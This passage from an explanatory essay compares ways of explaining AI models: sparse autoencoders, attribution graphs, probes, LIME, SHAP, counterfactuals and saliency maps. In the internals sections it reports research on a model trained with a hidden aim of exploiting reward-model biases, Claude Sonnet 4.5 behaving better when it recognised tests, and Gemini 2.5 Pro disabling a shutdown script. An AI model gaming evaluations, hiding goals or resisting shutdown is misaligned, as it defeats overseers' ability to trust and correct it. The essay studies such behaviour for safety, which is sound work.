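The first part is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between *x* and *x̂*. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Raising λ makes the SAE use fewer items for each activation but reconstruct it less accurately. Developers usually fix the length of each *d*ᵢ, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by making the items longer and the amounts smaller.

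Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed a new design in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* because this penalty, known as L1, has unwanted effects. For example, it grows with the size of each *f*ᵢ, so it also shrinks the amounts of items that belong in the reconstruction. Some later SAEs instead penalise the number of items in use.

The loss doesn't refer to human concepts, so researchers label each item, or have a language model label it, based on the texts that activate it most strongly. They call the items "features", which are distinct from the input features in feature attribution. Amodei mentions features for hedging or hesitating and for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more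 concepts.

### Attribution graphs and causal tests

An SAE shows what a network represents at one layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build attribution graphs to trace how a network gets from input to output. A language model has attention layers, which move information between words, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using features. Its loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. They then replace the MLPs with the transcoder to get a replacement model whose parts are easier to label.

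The replacement model is only approximate. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing part of every MLP output back in as an "error node", which they can't interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns. The corrected version now gives exactly the original's output for that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

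contribution = activation of the first feature × weight of the connection

For example, if a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature had a weight of 0.5, it would contribute 2 to that feature's input. The graph shows these contributions as arrows. Ameisen and colleagues then remove the features and arrows that matter least. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows may still remain, so researchers group related features by hand to make the diagram readable.

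Without corrections for each prompt, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next word as the original model on 50% of prompts. That sample excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. The corrected version always agrees with the original because Ameisen and colleagues built it to, but it could still reach the answer by a different route, so they treat each graph as a hypothesis.

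To test the hypothesis, researchers change a component inside the original model while it runs and watch the output. They may suppress a feature, amplify it or replace it with another. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and added "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer. The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the network was using both routes.

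### A rhyme, from hypothesis to intervention

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The attribution graph suggested that the model was planning ahead. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, because a language model produces text one word at a time.

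They tested this by intervening at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. Suppressing both rhymes and adding a feature for "green" affected the last word only if they did it at the line break. When they injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

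The 70% figure is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because pushing a word into a network might make it produce that word whether or not it normally plans. The other two results are more convincing. The intervention worked at only one position, and it changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not always plan. The method also copies attention patterns without explaining them, so it can't show why a network moves information from one word to another. This limitation hid an important step in another case, in which the model began to answer a disguised request for bomb-making instructions and then refused. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they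 tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

One of those cases is closer to Amodei's worry about deception. Other researchers had given a model the hidden aim of exploiting known biases in the reward models that score answers during training, and had penalised it for mentioning those biases. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 test dialogues, but in only one of the same 100 prompts without the dialogue format. One sign of the hidden aim was that the model tended to add a rhyme about the poem it had just written. In one test, suppressing the group of related features cut the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

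But Lindsey and colleagues knew what they were looking for. Amodei describes an exercise in which teams had to find a flaw others had planted in a model. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, but a simple semantic search also did well in this kind of exercise. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss some computations that matter for safety, so finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

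### Setbacks for sparse autoencoders

SAEs have often done worse than simpler methods when researchers tested both on the same task. Wu and colleagues compared methods on two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using 500 concepts for each task. In the steering tasks, each method had to make the model include a concept in its answer to an ordinary instruction. A language model then graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the grades with a harmonic mean, which gives low grades more weight. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

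Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which means training the model further. SAEs were not competitive, and a very simple method, difference-in-means, beat them at both detecting concepts and steering. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation of examples without the concept from the average of those with it, and it needed only 144 labelled or generated examples per concept.

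Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was partly unfair to SAEs. They used labelled data to choose and name the features, and found that SAEs then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, on the same benchmark. This suggests that poor labels caused some of the earlier failure. But much of the appeal of SAEs was that they needed no labelled data, and researchers who have such data can also use difference-in-means.

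In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a second setback. They trained probes to detect harmful intent on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and included new jailbreaks. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999, which means it would score a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 999 times in 1,000.

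Smith and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe using only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. But a probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. Probes with about twenty features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on *x̂* instead of *x* also did worse, which suggests that the SAEs were discarding relevant information.

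SAEs did help Smith and colleagues clean their data. Only the harmless set contained questions, so one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was one that responded to question marks. They removed this and similar differences before running the comparison, so the SAEs may have contributed to the linear probe's success. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such accidental patterns about as well using simple methods without SAEs.

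After these results, Smith's team gave SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. The results are evidence against SAEs, but weaker evidence against studying internals in general, because linear probes and difference-in-means also read activations. The success of prompting is a bigger problem for using internals to control models. If a sentence in the prompt steers a model better than a change to its activations, there is little reason to change the activations, except where users might override the prompt with a jailbreak.

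### The move to measurable tasks

By December 2025, the DeepMind team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, partly on making them reconstruct activations more accurately, but couldn't tell how much a given improvement mattered. The team now recommends that researchers start from a safety problem and choose a proxy task, a measurable test on today's models where success would be real evidence of progress on the problem. It recommends that they then try the methods that take the least effort first, whether or not these involve internals.

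The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

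This is the best evidence so far for Amodei's argument, because the outputs alone had made the model look safer than it was. The 8% only approximates how the model would behave in real use, since the subtraction removed only part of the effect and may have disturbed other computations. The researchers used a simple steering vector, and SAEs did no better.

The team investigated another of its examples without access to the model's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, which looked like resistance to human control. After reading the model's written reasoning, the team suspected that conflicting instructions were causing the behaviour. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

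Defenders of the more ambitious programme reply that major discoveries often come from curiosity and that their uses are almost impossible to predict. Newton could not have said what mechanics would be good for before he invented it. If a group follows the DeepMind team's advice to drop exploratory projects that have no measurable results after a few weeks, it might abandon the most important ones. The team accepts that some researchers should do basic science, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy it. It also admits that a proxy task can mislead. For example, a lie detector might pass its benchmark by catching only models that openly write that they are about to lie.

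Lindsey and colleagues make a different argument for open-ended exploration. A probe can easily test a hypothesis, but they expect that forming the right one will often be the hardest step, especially as models become more capable. The rhyme study supports this, because they had expected the model to improvise and so would have had little reason to look for "rabbit" at the line break. The poor results for current SAEs don't rule out better versions, and *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* still considers it reasonable to work on those.

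### The objection from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that the ambitious programme can succeed. Large neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, with countless weak connections between their parts. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte. If such a short explanation were accurate, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model instead. Summaries also tend to leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers lie.

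Hendrycks and Hiscott also list many disappointments. Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear role until researchers tried a second dataset. Researchers at DeepMind worked for months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and identified components involved in one task, but those components explained the model's performance less well when the task's format changed slightly.

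The argument about size applies most strongly to a complete description of a model. An explanation of one behaviour needn't compress everything else in the weights, and the Dallas study found a useful intermediate step without doing so. Lindsey and colleagues agree that a faithful account of even a simple response seems to need an overwhelmingly large graph, but they found that networks reuse their parts. A feature that helps add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement and the publication year of a journal volume. Such reuse allows at least some compression. Smith and colleagues add that a decent approximation may be enough to detect deception.

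None of this answers the point about rare cases, because a partial account can reveal a problem but can't show that there are no others.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and amplifies or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest. This also involves reading and changing activations, so they agree with mechanistic researchers that it is worth looking inside, but disagree about the level of description. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which came after their essay, fits their view fairly well, since it relied on a single direction rather than a detailed circuit. But their approach has had setbacks too. In tests by Wu and colleagues, prompting was better at steering than linear artificial tomography, a method from representation engineering.

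### Who can use the results today

Unless a model's weights are public, only its developers can use these methods. Probes are the most practical, and Smith and colleagues expect that companies could already use them for cheap monitoring of unsafe behaviour. Attribution graphs need more expertise, and somebody must first train a transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that, when the method works, a trained researcher can get the overall picture of a graph in an hour or two, but checking it takes longer. Amodei bet in 2025 that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

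People who only see a model's outputs benefit indirectly, if developers find a fault and fix it before release. Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model reached a medical diagnosis, but they used textbook symptoms and offered the work only as a proof of concept. Amodei notes that opaque models can't legally be used for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation, and hopes that interpretability will change this. For now, the loan officer and the rejected applicant can't use a probe or an attribution graph. The bank's developers could look for postcodes in the lending model's activations, but rescoring an application with a different postcode would take less work.

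## The case for explaining a model through its inputs and outputs

Rescoring an application with a different postcode is a small experiment on the model. Model-agnostic methods, which need only a model's inputs and outputs, extend this idea by running the model on many altered inputs and summarising how its outputs change.

Methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs work on any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that this matters because many of the best classifiers are not interpretable, and because these methods will also work on future models. A bank that replaces its logistic regression with a neural network can keep explaining its decisions in the same form. It can also compare what the two models depend on before it switches.

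Outsiders can use these methods without the model's weights, which companies often keep secret, as long as they can send inputs to the model and see the outputs. The explanations refer to things like debts and missed payments, which a loan officer or an applicant already understands. They can also use simpler features than the model does. A text classifier may receive each word as a long list of numbers, but LIME reports the effect of the word itself.

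In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) consider how an explanation could help someone whose application has been refused. She could use it to understand the decision, contest it, or learn what to change before she applies again. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. Even their small demonstration neural network had 941 weights, and an account of how those weights interact would be hard to convey and of little practical use to her.

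### One refusal and four possible scores

Suppose the bank's model estimates an applicant's risk of default from two facts: whether her debts are high and whether she has missed a payment.

| Predicted risk of default | No missed payment | Missed payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low debt | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| High debt | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The bank refuses a loan when the risk is above 0.60. One applicant has high debt and a missed payment, so her risk is 0.80 and the bank turns her down.

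High debt adds 0.20 to the risk of someone with no missed payment, but 0.40 to the risk of someone who has missed one. Either figure can describe how much of her risk comes from her debt, so a method that gives debt a single number must use one of them or combine them.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME combines them by fitting a simple model to the cases around the applicant. It first describes the input as a set of parts that can be present or absent, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes altered copies by switching parts off at random, and runs the original model on each copy. Finally, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

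Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f*(*z*) is the original model's output for an altered copy *z*, and *z*′ is the same copy described by its parts. The weight π(*z*) shrinks as the copy gets less like the original input. Ω(*g*) penalises complexity in *g*, for example by capping the number of words the explanation may use. When *g* is linear, its coefficients are the explanation.

The loan model has only four possible inputs, so the fit can use all of them instead of a sample. The applicant's own case gets a weight of 1, the two cases that differ from hers in one respect get 0.5 each, and the case with low debt and no missed payment gets 0.25. The best linear fit then gives about 0.33 for debt and 0.23 for the missed payment. High debt adds 0.40 to the risk of people who, like her, have missed a payment, and 0.20 to the risk of people who haven't. The 0.33 is an average of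 these two effects, with the first weighted twice as heavily. The fit is approximate and puts her risk at 0.78 instead of 0.80.

An approximate explanation can still expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier correctly labelled 94% of posts outside its training data, but LIME's explanation of one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which its accuracy did not show.

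Ribeiro and colleagues also describe LIME's limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", switching patches of the image on and off won't reveal this, because no single patch is responsible. LIME's linear model will also fit poorly if the original model's response is very irregular even close to the case in question. They suggest measuring how well the linear model matches the original on the altered copies and showing users the result. Random sampling adds some uncertainty too, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's results.

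### Dividing a difference between features

Shapley values treat the input features as players in a game. The payoff to be divided is the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its output for some reference. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every group *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and *n* is the total number of features. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* have the applicant's values, so the right-hand bracket is the change in output when *i* is added to the group. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* when all the features are added in random order, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all possible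 orders.

Two features can be changed in only two orders. The reference is the person with low debt and no missed payment, whose risk is 0.30. If debt changes first, the risk rises by 0.20, and the missed payment then adds 0.30. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 0.10, and debt then adds 0.40. The averages are 0.30 for debt and 0.20 for the missed payment, which add up to the full difference of 0.50.

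Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions for scores that add up to an output. First, the scores and the reference output must sum exactly to the model's output, which the LIME-style fit above failed to do. Second, a feature missing from the input must get a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its score must not fall.

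Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME produces Shapley values if it uses the right weights. In the loan example, the linear fit has to match the applicant and the reference exactly and give the other two cases equal weight. It then returns the Shapley values, 0.30 and 0.20.

The uniqueness result is a strong argument for Shapley values, but it applies only after somebody has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models can't accept a blank, so the method has to substitute another value, and the choice of that value can change the answer completely. Suppose the reference person has low debt but has missed a payment. Her risk is 0.40, and she differs from the applicant only in debt. Debt now gets a Shapley value of 0.40 and the missed payment gets 0.

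Developers usually fill the gaps with values from many people instead of one, and then they must decide how to handle correlated features. Suppose a model uses only postcodes and predicts a risk of 0.80 in one half of a city and 0.40 in the other, with an average of 0.60. Everyone in the high-risk half has high debt, and nobody in the other half does. One version of SHAP calculates the expected risk given an applicant's debt. Because high debt reveals which half an applicant lives in, this version divides the 0.20 difference between a high-risk applicant's score and the average equally between postcode and debt, although the model never uses debt. The other version, called interventional, sets debt to the applicant's value and lets the postcode vary independently, so it attributes the full 0.20 to postcode and 0 to debt.

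*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only the interventional version guarantees a score of zero for a feature that doesn't affect the prediction. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the conditional version, but one of their approximations treats features as independent, which leads to the interventional version. A rejected applicant who sees only the word "SHAP" cannot tell which version she has received.

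Computation time is another difficulty. The number of groups doubles with every added feature, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. Software therefore often approximates the values from a sample of the groups. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a credit applicant whose approximate SHAP explanation lists a different set of important features when it is generated again with a different random seed.

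### Finding a change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation doesn't score features at all. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 and would have received the loan with £45,000. To find such a change, they keep the model fixed and search for an altered input *x*′ that solves

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ [*f*(*x*′) − *y*′]² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

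The target output is *y*′, and *d* measures how far the altered input is from the real one, *x*. The number λ sets the importance of reaching the target. In practice, the search starts again with a larger λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature *k* typically varies in the data. A change of £5,000 therefore counts for less if incomes vary widely. This distance also tends to leave most features alone, so the result fits in a short sentence. It needs adjusting for a yes-or-no feature such as a missed payment, because if most people have the same value, the median deviation is zero.

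Either of two smallest changes would have got the refused applicant approved. With low debt her risk would be 0.40, and without the missed payment it would be 0.50.

The choice of distance strongly affects the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained their 941-weight network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then searched for the closest inputs that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search could set race to values such as 0.3, although the data recorded it as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Their preferred distance left the grade averages unchanged and mostly altered the exam scores.

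For both Black students in the sample, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it includes only some of the facts the decision depended on.

Counterfactuals work less well for images. Tiny changes to an image's pixels, often too small to see, can make a network classify it as something else. Such a change satisfies the formula but explains nothing to a person. Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals for images need more research before anyone can rely on them.

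### Why the answers differ

The loan model hasn't changed, but the methods have given four different accounts of one refusal.

| Method | Debt | Missed payment | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME-style fit | 0.33 | 0.23 | How does the risk respond to each factor among cases like hers? |
| Shapley values, reference with low debt and no missed payment | 0.30 | 0.20 | How should the method divide the gap of 0.50 between her and this person? |
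| Shapley values, reference with low debt and a missed payment | 0.40 | 0 | How should the method divide the gap of 0.40 between her and this person? |
| Counterfactual | Low debt would win approval | No missed payment would win approval | What single change would reverse the decision? |

Each of these correctly answers the question in the last column, apart from the small error in the linear fit. They mislead when someone takes one as the answer to a different question. For example, the bank would have approved her without the missed payment, but the missed payment's Shapley value is 0 because the reference person had missed one too. Someone might take that 0 to mean that the missed payment made no difference to the refusal.

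None of the methods shows whether paying off her debts would make her less likely to default. Martens and colleagues distinguish why a system denied someone credit from why she is not creditworthy. An accurate model may rely on facts that correlate with default without causing it, so explaining the model does not explain why people default. The counterfactual also does not show that she could make the change.

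### Saliency maps that ignore the model

An explanation can fail to reflect the model even when the question is clear. In the best-known demonstration, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a saliency map that explains the network should change.

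Maps made from plain gradients did change, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced almost the same maps throughout, even from a completely random network, and so did a method that combines it with GradCAM. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects in an image without using a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the label "bird" regardless of what the network has learned.

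In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. When the weights were randomised instead, the positive and negative values in its maps were soon unrelated to the originals, but the shape of the bird remained visible, so a person judging by eye could have missed the difference.

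Later researchers questioned how much the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data. It used images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted the right object and produced different maps for trained and random networks. Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph, so it is hard to say which version of the test is fairer. The original test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, whose maps changed greatly when its weights were randomised. Passing is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still describe the model badly.

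These results do not count against LIME or SHAP in the same way, because both compute their scores from the model's outputs. If randomizing the weights changes those outputs, the scores generally change too. Guided backpropagation uses the network's weights, but its maps barely depended on them, so access to a model's internals does not by itself make an explanation faithful.

### When methods disagree

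For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed on whether a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

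The interviewees did not mind if the numbers differed, because nearly all thought scores from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and with which sign. By this standard, LIME's 0.33 and 0.23 agree with Shapley values of 0.30 and 0.20. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is the fraction of the top *k* features that two explanations share, so if three of the top five match, the agreement is 0.6. They tested six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across different types of model.

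They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Defenders of these methods can reply that disagreement doesn't prove error. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, argue that we should expect LIME and SHAP to differ even when both are faithful, because they make different assumptions. The loan example supports this, since changing only the reference person changed the Shapley values. But the reply helps only people who know which assumptions they want, and many apparently don't. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, users of feature attribution named 16 techniques. About half the respondents had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, 47% because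 it was popular, and only 29% cited rigorous research.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could reduce confusion for users, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful, because two methods can share a mistake. The paper treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks on a model, which is easier to defend than the claim that any one explanation gives the reason for an output.

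### Explanations that hide a biased rule

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest owner of a biased model can manipulate what these methods report, so that a discriminatory rule appears harmless. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks, but defences against known attacks may not stop new ones.

Counterfactuals can be abused in a simpler way, because there are usually several to choose from. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that truthfully tells a woman it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked to borrow less, but doesn't tell her that it would also have approved the loan if she were a man.

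This weakens the claim that outsiders can hold a company to account without seeing its weights. They can if they choose the inputs themselves and know they are querying the model the bank really uses. If the bank runs the method and passes on the result, they have to trust the bank. Wachter and colleagues suggest that large-scale statistical analysis uncovers systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do. A regulator can compare the bank's decisions about many real applicants, and if the model discriminates, this will normally show up in those decisions, whatever its explanations look like.

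### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, identify a problem that remains even when everyone is honest and the computation is exact. They ask whether a user can tell from a feature's score how a small change in that feature would affect the model's output, such as whether the applicant's predicted risk would rise or fall if her debt grew slightly.

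Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if each feature gets the score it would have had alone whenever the model adds up a separate function of each feature. The theorem applies to SHAP and integrated gradients, which meet both conditions, but not to LIME or plain gradients.

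The theorem also needs two assumptions about the setting. First, the feature must be able to take a continuous range of values around the applicant's, and the baseline must include some values outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the class of models that the model could belong to must include ones that behave near the applicant in either of the two ways the user wants to tell apart, and that take any simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this, but the loan model above, with its two yes-or-no inputs, does not.

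Under these assumptions, any rule that chooses between the two behaviours from the feature scores alone obeys

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability that the user correctly recognises the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability that they correctly recognise the second. Each is measured on the model where the rule does worst. A user who tosses a coin gets 0.5 on both, and no rule for reading the scores can guarantee more than that.

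A case with one feature shows why. Suppose debt is the only input and can take any value. Completeness fixes its score at the applicant's risk minus the average risk in the baseline. If both are 0.50, the score is 0. But her risk could be rising, falling or flat as debt increases from its current level, as long as the model's behavior elsewhere keeps the average at 0.50. Because the score depends on the model's behavior far from the applicant, it can't be used to work out how a small change in her debt would affect her risk.

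The theorem is about guarantees and doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about most real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For one very simple family of curves, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and moved one feature at a time up and down by a tenth of its range to find the true response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

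Researchers do read scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival, as measured by the hazard ratio. The study's conclusion may be right, but a Shapley value near zero doesn't guarantee it.

A defender of SHAP could answer that Shapley values were never meant to predict the effect of small changes. In the example with one feature, the score of 0 is correct because the applicant's risk equals the average. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but applicants still can't learn from the scores whether to raise or lower a feature, which many people would expect from an explanation.

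Other theorems concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, a list of scores can fail to capture even very simple functions, and it proposes scoring groups of features together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), much of which its author has checked with the proof software Lean, finds that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be at once faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it orders every pair of features). Suppose total debt and credit-card balance carry almost the same information. A bank that retrains its model may get one that is just as accurate but relies on the other feature, so a faithful ranking would have to change. Reporting the two as tied would avoid the problem but make the ranking less complete.

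### Starting from a stated question

The most useful reply to this evidence is that researchers should judge a method by how well it answers a question they have stated beforehand. Bilodeau and colleagues reach this view themselves. Once the question is clear, repeated queries to the model can often answer it directly, so they do not conclude that explaining a model from outside is hopeless.

Take the question of whether a model responds to a feature that it ought to ignore. They propose trying *n* random values of the feature close to the original and checking whether any of them moves the output by more than some threshold ε. This test never raises a false alarm. Its chance of detecting a real effect is

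1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range the user cares about and *L* is a limit on how fast the output can change as the input does. If *L* is 1 and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the feature moves by up to 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance of finding it. The cost grows quickly when several features change together, though. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features need roughly 20,000 queries for a 90% chance.

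Researchers rarely state their question so exactly. Only 11% of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed contained a formal definition of what an explanation was supposed to achieve. They see this as one reason the field keeps producing methods without finding out which are best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers a more modest remedy, a checklist for reporting how researchers produced their scores. In the loan example, naming the reference person in the report would be enough to explain why the missed payment got a score of 0.

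The question an explanation should answer also depends on who is asking. Martens and colleagues describe a rejected applicant who receives a SHAP list of the 100 most important features, when a counterfactual would have told her that another $200 of income was enough. A developer looking for faults might prefer the long list. A bank may not want to give the applicant the counterfactual, because it can reveal a decision threshold that the bank regards as confidential.

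Many practitioners already find these methods worthwhile. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% said explanations had helped significantly with their project, and another 32% said they had helped moderately. However, 44% also said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and nearly a quarter had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it. The survey recorded respondents' impressions, so it can't show whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

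Direct queries avoid some of this uncertainty because each one shows what the model does with a particular input. The bank still has to decide which of the many inputs to vary and in what combinations. The detection guarantee also requires a known limit on how fast the score can change, and the bank may not have a useful limit for a large neural network.

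## The case for models simple enough to need no separate explanation

The bank would not need to query its model in this way if its staff could read the decision rule. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for decisions that can seriously harm someone, such as whether to grant a prisoner parole. An interpretable model is designed to be simple enough for a person to follow its rule. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret.

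### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin argues mainly against explanations that are simpler models built to imitate the black box. If such an explanation matched the black box on every input, the bank could use the explanation and discard the original. An explanation that can't replace the black box must therefore differ from it somewhere. If the two agree on 90% of applicants, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, repeat the argument for neural networks and language models, though they accept that post-hoc methods help with tasks such as debugging.

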